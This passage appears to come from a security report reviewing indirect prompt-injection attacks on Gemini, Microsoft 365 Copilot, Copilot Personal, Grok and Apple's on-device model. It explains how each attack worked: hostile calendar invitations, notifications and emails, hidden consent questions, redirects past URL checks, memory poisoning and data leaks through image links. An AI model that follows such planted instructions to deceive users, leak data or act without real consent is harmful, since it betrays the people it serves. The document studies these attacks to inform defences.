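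A matrix then turns each pair into a rating. For example, a very likely attack is a critical risk if its impact is critical and a high risk if its impact is moderate. Four scenarios rate as critical, two as very high and four as high. That is 10 of 14, or 71%, at high or above, but the paper gives 73% throughout. The authors may have counted the Zoom stream twice, since their table lists it once for invitations and once for email, and 11 of 15 is 73%. Of the 11 scenarios they demonstrated, 8 rate high or above, which is also 73%.

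The two percentage points matter much less than how the scores were produced. The researchers assigned all of them, and the likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. None of the six factors is an attack success rate. The paper reports demonstrations on video but not how many attempts each one took, so a payload that worked one time in twenty would get the same 2.5 as one that worked every time. "Very likely" fairly describes how little stood in the attacker's way, but not how likely an attack on a Gemini user was in 2025.

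The second set of scores adds up to 7, for an average of 1.17 (7 ÷ 6), just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". On this basis, the researchers estimate that defences would bring every risk down to medium or lower. They reasoned about what a determined attacker would need, but did not build the defences and attack them. Their answer is sensitive to small changes. If the attacker needed a month instead of several, preparation would score 1, the average would rise to 1.33, and the attacks would become "moderately likely". The six scenarios now at medium would then go back up to high.

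The estimate is also based on defences the researchers proposed, not the ones Google deployed. One proposal is that agents should share only their output with the orchestrator, but by the researchers' account Gemini's agents already did this, and the hostile title passed through in that output. The more promising proposals would have targeted the steps the attack relied on, for example by requiring the user's confirmation before starting a new agent once a tool has brought in outside data.

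### Whose invitations reach the calendar

A stranger's invitation might never get onto the calendar, because users can set Google Calendar to add all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to. Andy Wen, a security director for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for their demonstrations. The researchers answered that they had carried out some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles.

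Google Calendar's default for invitations from unknown senders has changed. Google added the known-sender option in July 2022, and its *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defined known senders as people at the same company, people in the user's contacts and people the user has interacted with before. The default then was still to show everyone's invitations, according to Chrome Unboxed, a news site about Google products. More recently, Brown University has described the known-sender setting to its staff and students as a new default that protects against malicious invitations. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, also treats it as the default. Zeeg's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* dates the start of the change to 15 February for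 some users but gives no year. It is therefore unclear which default an ordinary user had in early 2025, and it may have varied between users.

Nassi and colleagues anticipated the objection and offered three replies. Most people never change their settings. Google warns users that the known-sender option can reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which may discourage users from choosing it. And many people with a motive to attack are already known to the victim, such as a jealous spouse, a boss who wants to know where an employee is, or a former friend.

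The first two replies work only if the default setting accepts invitations from everyone. A strict default protects people who never change their settings, and the warning no longer matters because nobody has to choose anything. The third reply holds under either default. A stalking partner is in the victim's contacts list, so the known-sender setting would let the invitation through. It may also let through an invitation from a stranger who has first exchanged a few emails with the victim.

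The email attacks are a stronger reply to the objection than any of these, because the calendar's settings don't affect the inbox. The researchers started the Zoom stream and leaked a subject line using only emails. The stricter default is still an improvement, since it removes the easiest route for a stranger with a long list of addresses.

A second objection is that the attack needs the victim's help. The user has to ask Gemini about events or emails and, in most scenarios, say something afterwards. If the user checks the calendar app directly instead, the event title never enters Gemini's context. The researchers reply that people check their meetings and messages several times a day, and they call this a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between one that needs a click and one that needs no action. Their reply is reasonable for people who already check their calendar through Gemini. But the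 researchers did not measure how many people do this, and the score of 2 for user interaction is based on the assumption that they do.

### Google's fixes, and another invitation

The researchers sent their report to Google on 22 February 2025 through its reward programme for people who find security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers by video on 6 March. On 26 June it asked them to include its statement in their paper. The findings became public in August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas.

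Google says that by then it had deployed several layers of defence to all users, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google tested them internally with the researchers' prompts and many variations. Wen told Wired that the research had accelerated this work, that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws, and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare". No outside account of the study names a victim either.

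Google's statement describes the techniques as "theoretical", a word that would fit the worm better than the attacks Google had received videos of. The fixes stopped the original form of delayed tool invocation, but SafeBreach later bypassed them with messages that arrived as phone notifications.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack that began with a calendar invitation. The payload was in the event's description instead of its title, and TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* describes it as plain language that did not look suspicious. It did nothing until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on a certain day. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data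 Theft via Google Gemini* reports that this bypassed the calendar's privacy controls and leaked the meetings to the attacker.

Miggo's attack is simpler than the theft of the six titles. It opened no web page and started no other app, so the checks on suspicious addresses could not detect it. The calendar supplied the malicious instructions, held the private data and provided a way to send it out, much as Willison had observed of email tools. In the terms of the 2025 study, the attack was tool misuse. Creating an event that other people can read can send them private data, but the researchers had used tool misuse only to delete and add appointments, so it had looked like the mild class, with a single scenario rated medium.

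SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Google had also fixed this vulnerability by the time the finding came out. As with the 2025 study, the news reports describe a demonstration by researchers, not a theft from a real user.

### The attack as a chain of stages

Nassi returned to the calendar attack in a broader study, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for such attacks, since the injection is often only the start. They borrow the kill chain, which security teams use to divide an intrusion into stages, and define seven stages for promptware. The version of the calendar attack that ends in a Zoom stream goes through five of them.

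| Stage | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The user's question brings the invitation's title into Gemini's context |
| Privilege escalation | The title persuades Gemini to take on a new role and wait for a reply |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | The invitation stays in the calendar, and Gemini may read it again |
| Command and control | None |
| Lateral movement | Gemini starts the Zoom app |
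| Action on objective | Zoom streams video of the victim |

The attack did not include reconnaissance, in which the payload makes the model look for files and tools it could use. The researchers already knew what Gemini could do and wrote the event title accordingly. The attack also lacked command and control, which would have let the attacker keep sending new instructions to the hijacked assistant, because the researchers used a fixed event title.

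Some of the five stages fit this attack loosely. Brodt and colleagues equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking, which they define as getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. But Gemini routinely opened links and windows for users, and no safety training forbade it. By waiting a turn, the attackers instead got around Google's rule about when an agent could start. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that injection alone may be enough when the model would normally perform the action. Persistence is also weak here. The payload comes back only if the user asks about events again and the calendar agent returns that one, whereas a false entry in Gemini's saved memory would affect every conversation.

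Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 got through two or three stages, most of the later ones got through four or five, and none got past five. The researchers interpret this as the evolution of a new kind of malware. Part of the trend probably reflects changes in the products, since an attacker can't achieve persistence or lateral movement through an assistant that has no memory and no access to other apps.

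The scheme is more useful for working out where a defence could stop an attack. Asking the user to confirm would stop both the Zoom stream and the opening of the window. It wouldn't stop the abusive message about a false diagnosis, which calls no other agent and starts no app. Once the invitation's title is in the context, the only remaining chance to stop that message is to check Gemini's words before the user hears them.

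## Phone notifications that hijacked Gemini's voice assistant

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar study, later looked for a way around Google's fixes to Gemini. He replaced the calendar invitation with a text message, and most of the attacks that the fixes were supposed to stop worked again. SafeBreach published the result on 3 June 2026.

### Every messaging app as a source

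On Android, the Utilities agent that opened web addresses and apps in the calendar study can also read the user's notifications. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, users can ask Gemini whether they have new messages, ask for everything from one person or group, and dictate a reply. The agent's tool adds the text of the notifications to Gemini's context. Using a payload much like the ones from the calendar study, Yair found that Gemini would follow instructions in that text.

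This tool turned every app that could trigger a notification into a source. SafeBreach names SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger. The earlier count of thirty routes treated notifications as a single source, but each messaging app on a phone gives an attacker another way to reach it. The makers of those apps could do little about this, since the apps only displayed what the sender had written.

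SafeBreach overstates the attack surface by calling it "effectively infinite". The attacker needs a phone number, a username or a shared workspace. The user must have given Google's app access to notifications and must ask Gemini to read them. The Hacker News reports that Gemini cannot read notifications on iPhones or on the web, so the attack worked only on Android. Some messaging apps also hold back messages from strangers, but SafeBreach doesn't discuss how much protection that gives.

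### Listening without looking

People who ask Gemini to read their notifications aloud are more likely to have their hands or eyes busy than people who swipe down to read them on the screen, and Yair's main example is someone driving. Such a user cannot check what Gemini says against the original message. Gemini also summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text, so a driver has no reason to expect the sender's exact words.

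Speech also makes it easier to get a reply from the victim. When Gemini asks a question aloud, it turns on the microphone and waits for an answer. The calendar attack depended on the user saying "thanks" or something similar, but a notification could make Gemini ask a question, which most people answer. This made attacks that needed several replies more practical by voice than by text.

### A false message from a real contact

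In Yair's first result, the payload changed only what Gemini said about the notifications and needed no tool call beyond the one the user had asked for. In SafeBreach's example, an attacker who knows the name of the victim's manager makes Gemini announce a fake WhatsApp message from that manager, asking the victim to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder.

A second version worked even if the attacker didn't know any names. When Gemini reads notifications, it loads the names of the people who sent them. The payload contained an instruction to take the first real name Gemini found and attribute the attacker's message to that person. An attacker could therefore send the same text to thousands of people, and each would hear it attributed to someone who had really written to them.

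The version without a name works only if at least one other message is waiting. The first name among the waiting messages might be that of a colleague, a child or the dentist's reminder service, so the false message has to sound plausible from any of them. SafeBreach demonstrated both versions on video but did not test whether people would do what the message asked. A victim who later checked the phone would not find the message in the supposed sender's chat.

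Even so, this is a more convincing form of phishing than the link in the 2025 study, because it exploits the user's trust in a friend or colleague as well as in Google's assistant. Google's new restrictions on tools could not stop it, since it did all its harm through Gemini's words, like the abusive message about a false diagnosis.

### How Gemini seemed to check a "yes"

Opening a window was harder because Google had stopped injected instructions from triggering a chain of tools and had blocked delayed tool invocation. When Yair hid an instruction to open the window once the user said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time.

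Yair then tested what else Gemini would accept. It opened the window when the user asked directly, and also when the payload made Gemini openly ask whether the user wanted the window open and the user said "yes". Yair concluded that a security check was comparing the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission. "Thanks" after a list of messages would fail this check.

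This account of the check is an inference. The Hacker News describes the work as black-box testing, meaning Yair could see the inputs and outputs but not the software in between, and SafeBreach says only that the check "probably" worked this way. The main model could have produced the same results if Google had trained or instructed it to act only when the latest exchange looked like consent. That would make the flaw harder to fix, because programmers can't edit a model's judgement directly the way they can rewrite a separate check.

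In either case, the rule was a reasonable response to the calendar attack, because it required the user to have just agreed to the action. But it relied on the user having heard what Gemini asked.

### Two questions and one answer

A technique that Yair calls Fake Context Alignment exploited this gap. The payload made Gemini ask the user two questions. One was a request for permission to carry out the attacker's action, in a form the user would not take in. The other was harmless, and the user answered it.

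Yair found two ways to hide the real question from the user. Gemini could ask it aloud in a language the user didn't speak, which the user might dismiss as a glitch, or show it on the screen as a kind of text that Gemini's speech software did not read out. Yair then combined the two, so the driver heard nothing odd and would have seen only unfamiliar writing if they had glanced at the screen.

| Step | What the conversation's text contains | What the driver is aware of |
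|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to read new messages | The same request |
| 2 | The messages, including the attacker's | Nothing yet |
| 3 | A question about opening the window, then a harmless question | The harmless question |
| 4 | "Yes" | Answering the harmless question |
| 5 | A request to the Home agent to open the window | Possibly nothing, since the window is at home |

The text of this conversation looks like proper consent, with a question followed by a "yes". A text-only check cannot find the problem, because what the driver heard differed from the text. The attacker had also, in effect, written the request for permission, since it came from the model that was already following the payload.

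SafeBreach advises developers to track every channel between the assistant and its user, including output the user may not notice. Accepting a "yes" only in reply to words Gemini had spoken might be enough to counter the silent question, but it would not help with the foreign-language question, which Gemini did speak. Software could perhaps reject a question in a different language from the rest of the conversation, but many households speak more than one.

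Attacks had already exploited the gap between what a voice assistant does and what its user hears. In SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019), security researchers built voice apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Home that gave a fake error message and then appeared to stop. The apps kept running silently by "speaking" characters that the software could not pronounce. After a long silence, the speaker announced a security update and asked for the user's password. Other versions said goodbye and kept listening.

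The user had to open a malicious app for this to work, and the researchers added the deception after Amazon and Google had reviewed the apps. Yair's victims only had to receive a message and ask Gemini to read it, without installing or opening anything.

### Earlier attacks by sound

Most earlier attacks on voice assistants imitated a user speaking. Fortune (2017) reported that a Burger King television advert ended with Google's wake phrase and a question about the Whopper, which made Google Home speakers read out the burger's Wikipedia page. Google blocked the advert, but Burger King got round the block the same evening with slightly different versions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, hid spoken commands in ultrasound, which people cannot hear but a microphone's circuits distort back into recognisable speech. They tested this on 16 models of phone, speaker and other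 devices, and warned that the assistant's screen and spoken replies might reveal the attack. *Light Commands* (2020) used a laser to create the command signal inside the microphone, from more than 100 metres away and through glass. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Amazon Echo obey commands played through its own speaker, including commands to control household appliances and buy things on Amazon.

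These attacks succeeded because the devices did not reliably check who was speaking. Recognising the owner's voice would have stopped many of them, but not Yair's, in which the owner actually said "yes". The assistant's spoken reply might have exposed an ultrasonic attack, but it made Yair's attack look innocent.

Sound can carry an indirect prompt injection too. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings that a user might ask an assistant to transcribe or identify, making changes that sounded like natural echo. Across 13 models that process audio directly, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the goal, even with user requests that the researchers had not prepared for. The recordings also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft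 Azure run searches, download files and email out users' information. To prepare such a recording, an attacker needs access to the inner workings of the target model or a closely related one, whereas Yair got past Google's defences by trial and error without such access.

### What the hidden question unlocked

Fake Context Alignment again let Yair open a window through Google Home. SafeBreach also lists controlling the boiler and lights, finding the user's location from the phone's IP address, and downloading files to the phone.

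Streaming video of the victim over Zoom took an extra step, because Google had tightened its rules on web addresses. Gemini now checked each address against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous websites, and refused to open any that were unsafe or unrecognised. But it followed redirects from trusted sites without asking. Yair used one to make the phone open Zoom, join a meeting and stream live video.

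For this demonstration, Yair used a local server that the test phone treated as if it were safebreach.com, a trusted site. SafeBreach says its actual website has never redirected anyone to Zoom. A real attacker would need a site with a clean record. SafeBreach says almost any site gets one after serving harmless pages for a while, so the attacker would mostly need time.

Another new rule may have been more effective. Gemini seemed to refuse even a safe site's address if it had extra data attached, which would block the method the 2025 researchers used to steal meeting titles. SafeBreach says it recovered "almost all" of the effects from the earlier study, but its list does not include stealing meetings or emails.

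The new study also produced lasting effects, which the 2025 study had not. Yair made Gemini save a false name for the user, Danny, in its long-term memory, an attack known as memory poisoning. Because Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, the false entry could also affect Gemini on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker.

SafeBreach presents lasting effects as a new kind of harm that its earlier research had not identified. Its earlier demonstrations did not show such effects, but Nassi and colleagues had already included memory poisoning among their five classes of attack, citing Rehberger's work.

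A driver would probably miss the on-screen notice that Gemini showed when it saved Rehberger's false entries. The name "Danny" is harmless, but an attacker could do more with a standing instruction. Nassi and colleagues had suggested one that would make Gemini always recommend a particular investment, but Yair did not demonstrate that kind of entry.

The other lasting effect was a scheduled task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. SafeBreach does not report that the task sent these messages to an attacker. The task may still be useful to an attacker because, if it ran as planned, it would bring new notifications into Gemini's context every evening without the user asking. An attacker could send a new payload before each run. That would come close to command and control, the stage that Brodt and colleagues found missing from the calendar attack. SafeBreach showed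 Gemini creating the task but did not demonstrate using it to deliver new payloads.

| Effect | 2025 calendar study | Notification study |
|---|---|---|
| False message from a contact | Not attempted | Demonstrated |
| Window opened | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Boiler and lights controlled | Demonstrated | Listed as possible |
| Zoom stream started | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, using a redirect |
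| Meeting titles or email subjects stolen | Demonstrated | Not reported |
| False entry in long-term memory | Cited from Rehberger | Demonstrated |
| Recurring task created | Not achieved | Demonstrated |

### The fix and the evidence

Yair reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that it had fixed the problem. Google had improved its content classifier, a program that looks for malicious instructions in what Gemini reads. The fix was on Google's servers, so users did not have to update anything. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that SafeBreach published the details more than six months later to raise awareness and encourage stronger defences.

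A classifier could stop both the false messages and the hidden questions, because both begin with a hostile notification. But it doesn't fix the mismatch between what Gemini asks and what the user hears. No published account mentions a change to how Gemini checks a "yes", so the same trick might work again if the classifier missed a payload.

The timing also casts doubt on the 2025 study's forecast, in which Nassi and colleagues estimated that even an expert would need several months to get past good defences. Yair reported a way past Google's defences 52 days after Google asked the researchers to include its statement about those defences. However, the forecast was for different, stricter defences, and few attackers would have known Gemini as well as Yair did.

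Under the study's own scoring system, Yair's attack would score 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for the window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim and 2 for user interaction. Even if preparation scores 0, for more than a month's work, the total is 12 and the average is 2.0. That counts as "likely", while the forecast of 1.17 counted as "unlikely". The higher score raises the risk posed by an opened window from medium to very high. Anyone who copied the finished attack before the fix would have needed far less preparation.

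There is little evidence on how often the attack worked. The only rate SafeBreach gives is the 100% refusal of the older technique. It says that notification attacks work "reliably" but doesn't say how many attempts its demonstrations took or how often they failed. Ye and colleagues found that success can depend heavily on a payload's wording, so a video of one success is weak evidence of the overall rate. SafeBreach also doesn't report testing whether ordinary users would say "yes" after hearing a sentence of Chinese.

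The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique against real victims, and Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, attributes the same finding to the researchers. But SafeBreach cannot see other people's conversations with Gemini, so Google would be in a much better position to look for such attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI harms classifies the case as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", but its automatically generated explanation refers only to demonstrations.

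Users who do not want to rely on the classifier can stop Gemini from reading their notifications. They can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings, but they would also lose other functions, such as opening apps and controlling media. A narrower option is to turn off the Google app's access to notifications in Android's settings, but drivers would then have to wait until the car has stopped to read a message.

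## Emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own material, and can search the user's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites. An employee can ask what the firm agreed with a supplier without knowing where a colleague wrote it down. Outsiders cannot use an organisation's Copilot, but they can send emails to the mailboxes it can search.

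In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that one such email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. The company called the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details came out on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the case from public sources in *EchoLeak*, without repeating the attack.

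### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When a user asks Copilot a question, software searches for relevant passages and adds them, rather than the whole mailbox, to the model's context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Such searches commonly match passages to the question by meaning, so a short email on one subject would come up for only a few questions. The researchers sent a long email that covered many workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

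Suppose an employee asks Copilot how to apply for sick leave. The search returns the company's policy, a message the employee once sent their manager about an operation, and a passage from the stranger's email that looks like a guide to taking leave. The passage also contains an instruction to add the most sensitive information in the context to the end of the attacker's web address. Copilot writes an answer about sick leave that includes this address as the location of an image.

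To display the answer, the employee's browser requests the image. The attacker's server records the request, including the address that mentions the operation, and doesn't need to reply. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

| Step | Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the context | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | It did not recognise the email as an attack |
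| The model puts private data into an address | No separate barrier between outside text and internal data | The model followed the outsider's instruction |
| The answer includes the address | A filter that removes links to outside sites | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| The browser requests the address | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |
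| The user checks where the answer came from | Copilot's references to its sources | The answer left out the hostile email |

Ravia calls the second step a "scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directed what the model did with data from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one. This is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy.

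The researchers removed the need for a click in stages. In their first version, the address was a link that the employee had to click. Changing the link to an image made the request automatic, but the browser blocked images from sites Microsoft had not approved. The researchers then found a SharePoint service, on an approved domain, that would fetch the attacker's address, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams would fetch the address without an accepted invitation.

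EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use. The employee had to ask Copilot something that brought the email into its context, but did not have to open the email. The calendar attack on Gemini usually also needed a suitable reply from the user.

### Why trusted domains were not enough

The browser refused because of a content security policy, which is a web page's list of the sites the browser may load material from. Copilot's list for images had about thirty entries, and several covered every address under a large Microsoft domain.

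Such a list controls which sites the browser contacts, but not what those sites do next. Some services fetch other addresses, for example to preview a link in a chat. In EchoLeak, the browser requested the image from Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server. One such service is enough to bypass the list, and a company that approves an entire domain also approves any services added to it later. Yair's redirect got past Gemini's check on web addresses in much the same way.

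Data can leak through a link as well as an image, but the user has to click the link and might notice an odd address. If the assistant can open web pages itself, it can send the data without a click or the browser's permission, because the request comes from the provider's servers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and visit the attacker's web address with that data attached. An employer monitoring its own network and computers could have missed the theft. The researchers reported a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests.

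The data leaves in the request whichever channel the attacker uses, so inspecting the reply would be too late. A defence has to stop the request or keep private data out of it.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta. These descriptions are compatible. The basic method of theft was familiar, but Ravia argues that earlier attacks either required the user to direct a chatbot to hostile content or greatly restricted what could leak. EchoLeak let the attacker choose a victim and send them the payload.

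### An answer that did the damage

Google could respond to the attacks on Gemini by asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. In EchoLeak, there was no obvious point at which to ask. The employee asked Copilot for information, Copilot answered, and the browser displayed the answer. Copilot did not open an app or operate a device, and it used only the access to company data that the employee already had.

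Even a chatbot that only answers questions can expose a lot of data. According to Ravia, the attack could have leaked the entire chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's mail, files and chats, and details loaded at the start of a conversation, such as the user's name. Nobody can recall a contract or a medical message from an attacker's server, so this harm is harder to undo than opening a window.

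Ravia claimed that the attack could take "any data" from Copilot's context, but that context contains only part of what the account can read. A question about sick leave might bring in the message about the operation, but probably not next year's acquisition plans. However, the attacker's email could stay in the mailbox and be retrieved again when the employee asked about something else, so everything the account could read was at risk over time, rather than in a single answer. The researchers did not publish measurements of how much data an attacker could collect in a day or a month, or of how often Copilot followed the email's instructions after retrieving it.

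### Microsoft's fixes and the return of the leak

Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" and gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but both found that an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers had to do nothing to receive the fix and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

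Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real and in wide use, but the known victims were test accounts. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, but they predict that strict control over outgoing requests would prevent the automatic leak and that labels marking outside text would not be enough.

Their paper is inconsistent about one defence. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table of defences they mark a similar restriction as failing to stop zero-click theft. The first statement is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context cannot direct the model. With the restriction, however, an employee could no longer ask Copilot to compare a new supplier's offer with the firm's budget without first allowing the two to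 mix.

Microsoft's repairs did not end the problem. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). As before, the attacker sent an email and waited for the user to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three ways the data could get out.

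The first attack used another image, but this time Microsoft's Bing service fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025, so this looks like the Teams gap in a different service. In the second attack, Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link with confidential data in it, and the data leaked when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The third used Copilot's ability to run code. Microsoft intended that code to run without network access, but the researchers found a way to send data out.

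The saved file is particularly hard to catch with a defence that checks only Copilot's answers, because the request happens later and outside the conversation. Faisal observes that each ability Microsoft added, from displaying images to writing files and running code, had become a new way for data to leave. Microsoft had closed one sink while adding others.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers, but says "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells protection for AI systems, but three working attacks are good evidence for it.

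### A password in Copilot and chat histories in Grok

In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Copilot Personal is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) mainly discusses the danger to businesses. A business could still be exposed if an employee connected work accounts to Copilot Personal.

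CoSnitch began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The link filled in the attacker's request and submitted it. Copilot treated the request as something the signed-in user had typed, so better labels on emails and web pages would not have helped. The request kept running even if the user closed the tab immediately.

The attacker's request could make Copilot search any services the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In a test, Copilot found an email containing a password. It could then use its normal ability to fetch and summarise pages to open a web address containing the message. Varonis gives an example of a web request that carries the whole message, including the password, and also shows Copilot sending out an email sender's address. A longer set of data, combining a password, a board meeting, saved memories and company finances,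 appears to be an illustration of what an attacker could collect.

Varonis also found that a hostile web page could make Copilot save instructions in its long-term memory when the user asked it to summarize the page. Rehberger had already shown this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, in Gemini. In one example, Varonis used it to make Copilot treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. Changing the account's password would not remove the saved instructions, so the user would have to find and delete them in the memory settings.

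Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The fix for EchoLeak had taken about four months. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch against real victims. United Nations University reports a severity score of 8.8 for CoSnitch and says the enterprise version of Copilot had separate flaws, which Microsoft has also fixed.

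One of those was SearchLeak, which Varonis had disclosed in June. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click on a link could expose emails, security codes, calendar entries and files in Microsoft 365. The Next Web points out that the link led to a legitimate microsoft.com address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. Checking where the link led would have been little help to the victim. The click started the attack in both SearchLeak and CoSnitch, but completed the theft in the first version of EchoLeak.

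Two days after Microsoft fixed CoSnitch, the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack on Grok, the assistant made by xAI. The user asked Grok to summarise a web page, and instructions in the page made Grok send the user's data to the attacker. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) lists the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history among the data at risk. The service itself held this information, so even users who had never connected a mailbox were at risk.

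Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) calls the Grok attack zero-click because the user received no warning and did not have to click anything in the answer. But the attacker had to get the user to ask about a particular page, whereas EchoLeak's email could arrive before the user had any reason to think about its subject.

Grok's input checks did not stop the hidden instructions. Adversa AI argues that scanning incoming text is not enough, and that developers should restrict any tool call whose contents come from a fetched page. The same technique made Google's Gemini produce material it would normally refuse, though the technique's success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply since June. Adversa AI did not report stealing data from Gemini.

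Adversa AI told xAI about the Grok flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It published its findings the next day so that others could build defences, but withheld the working payload. Arntz reported on 25 August that xAI had still not acted. Neither Adversa AI nor Arntz named a real victim.

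## Apple's on-device model and the new Siri

Apple does more of its assistant's work on the user's device than Microsoft and xAI, whose assistants run on company servers. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple announced in June 2024, includes a small language model that runs on the phone or computer and a larger one in Apple's cloud. In April 2026 security researchers published an attack on the small model that worked in 76 of 100 trials. By then Apple was preparing a far more capable Siri that would read users' messages and act in their apps.

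### One model for every app

Apple's small model is part of the operating system. Apps send it requests and receive answers through a common interface, the Foundation Models framework. *Rotten Apples*, a technical account from RSAC, which runs the security conference of the same name, points out that apps apparently cannot reach the model any other way, so the operating system can check everything that goes in or out.

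Apple does not publish the details of these checks. The researchers inferred that each call passes through two filters. The first checks the app's request, and if it finds something unsafe, such as a swear word, the call fails before the model runs. The second checks the model's answer and can block it from reaching the user.

According to the researchers, the filters check for offensive or dangerous content, which is a different task from detecting a stranger's instructions. An instruction to forward a hotel booking contains nothing offensive, so such a filter might not block it.

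The shared model also means that one weakness can affect many apps. An attacker might need different wording for each app if they all used different models. Because they share Apple's model, an attacker who finds wording that works on it can try the same wording on every app that gives it outside text, and faces the same filters each time. Sharing also makes repairs easier, because Apple can fix the model or its filters once for all the apps.

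RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a companion post for general readers, estimates that between 100,000 and more than a million people were already using apps that the attack could affect. The estimate is based on the number of App Store reviews for apps that Apple had named as using the model. It assumes that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, a range that alone accounts for a tenfold spread in the result.

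The estimate also counts users of every named app, even apps that a stranger can't get text into, such as an exercise app that reads only its owner's workouts. But it leaves out every app that Apple had not named.

### RSAC's hundred prompts

The researchers imagined an iPhone app that uses the model to process emails, web pages or PDFs. The attacker controls part of that material and nothing else. To succeed, the attacker has to make the model follow the planted instruction and get the result past both filters.

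They surrounded the instruction with a computer-optimised string that looks like gibberish but causes the model to follow the instruction. They also disguised the forbidden words so that the filters did not detect them but the screen still displayed them normally. The string works with any instruction, so an attacker would not need a new one for each goal.

For the test, they made three pools of text. The first held ordinary tasks an app might set, such as changing a passage to American spelling. The second held offensive or harmful sentences that the model was supposed to refuse to write. The third held paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the harmless part of an email or web page. For each trial, they drew one item at random from each pool, hid the attack inside the Wikipedia text and sent the whole prompt to Apple's model through the operating system.

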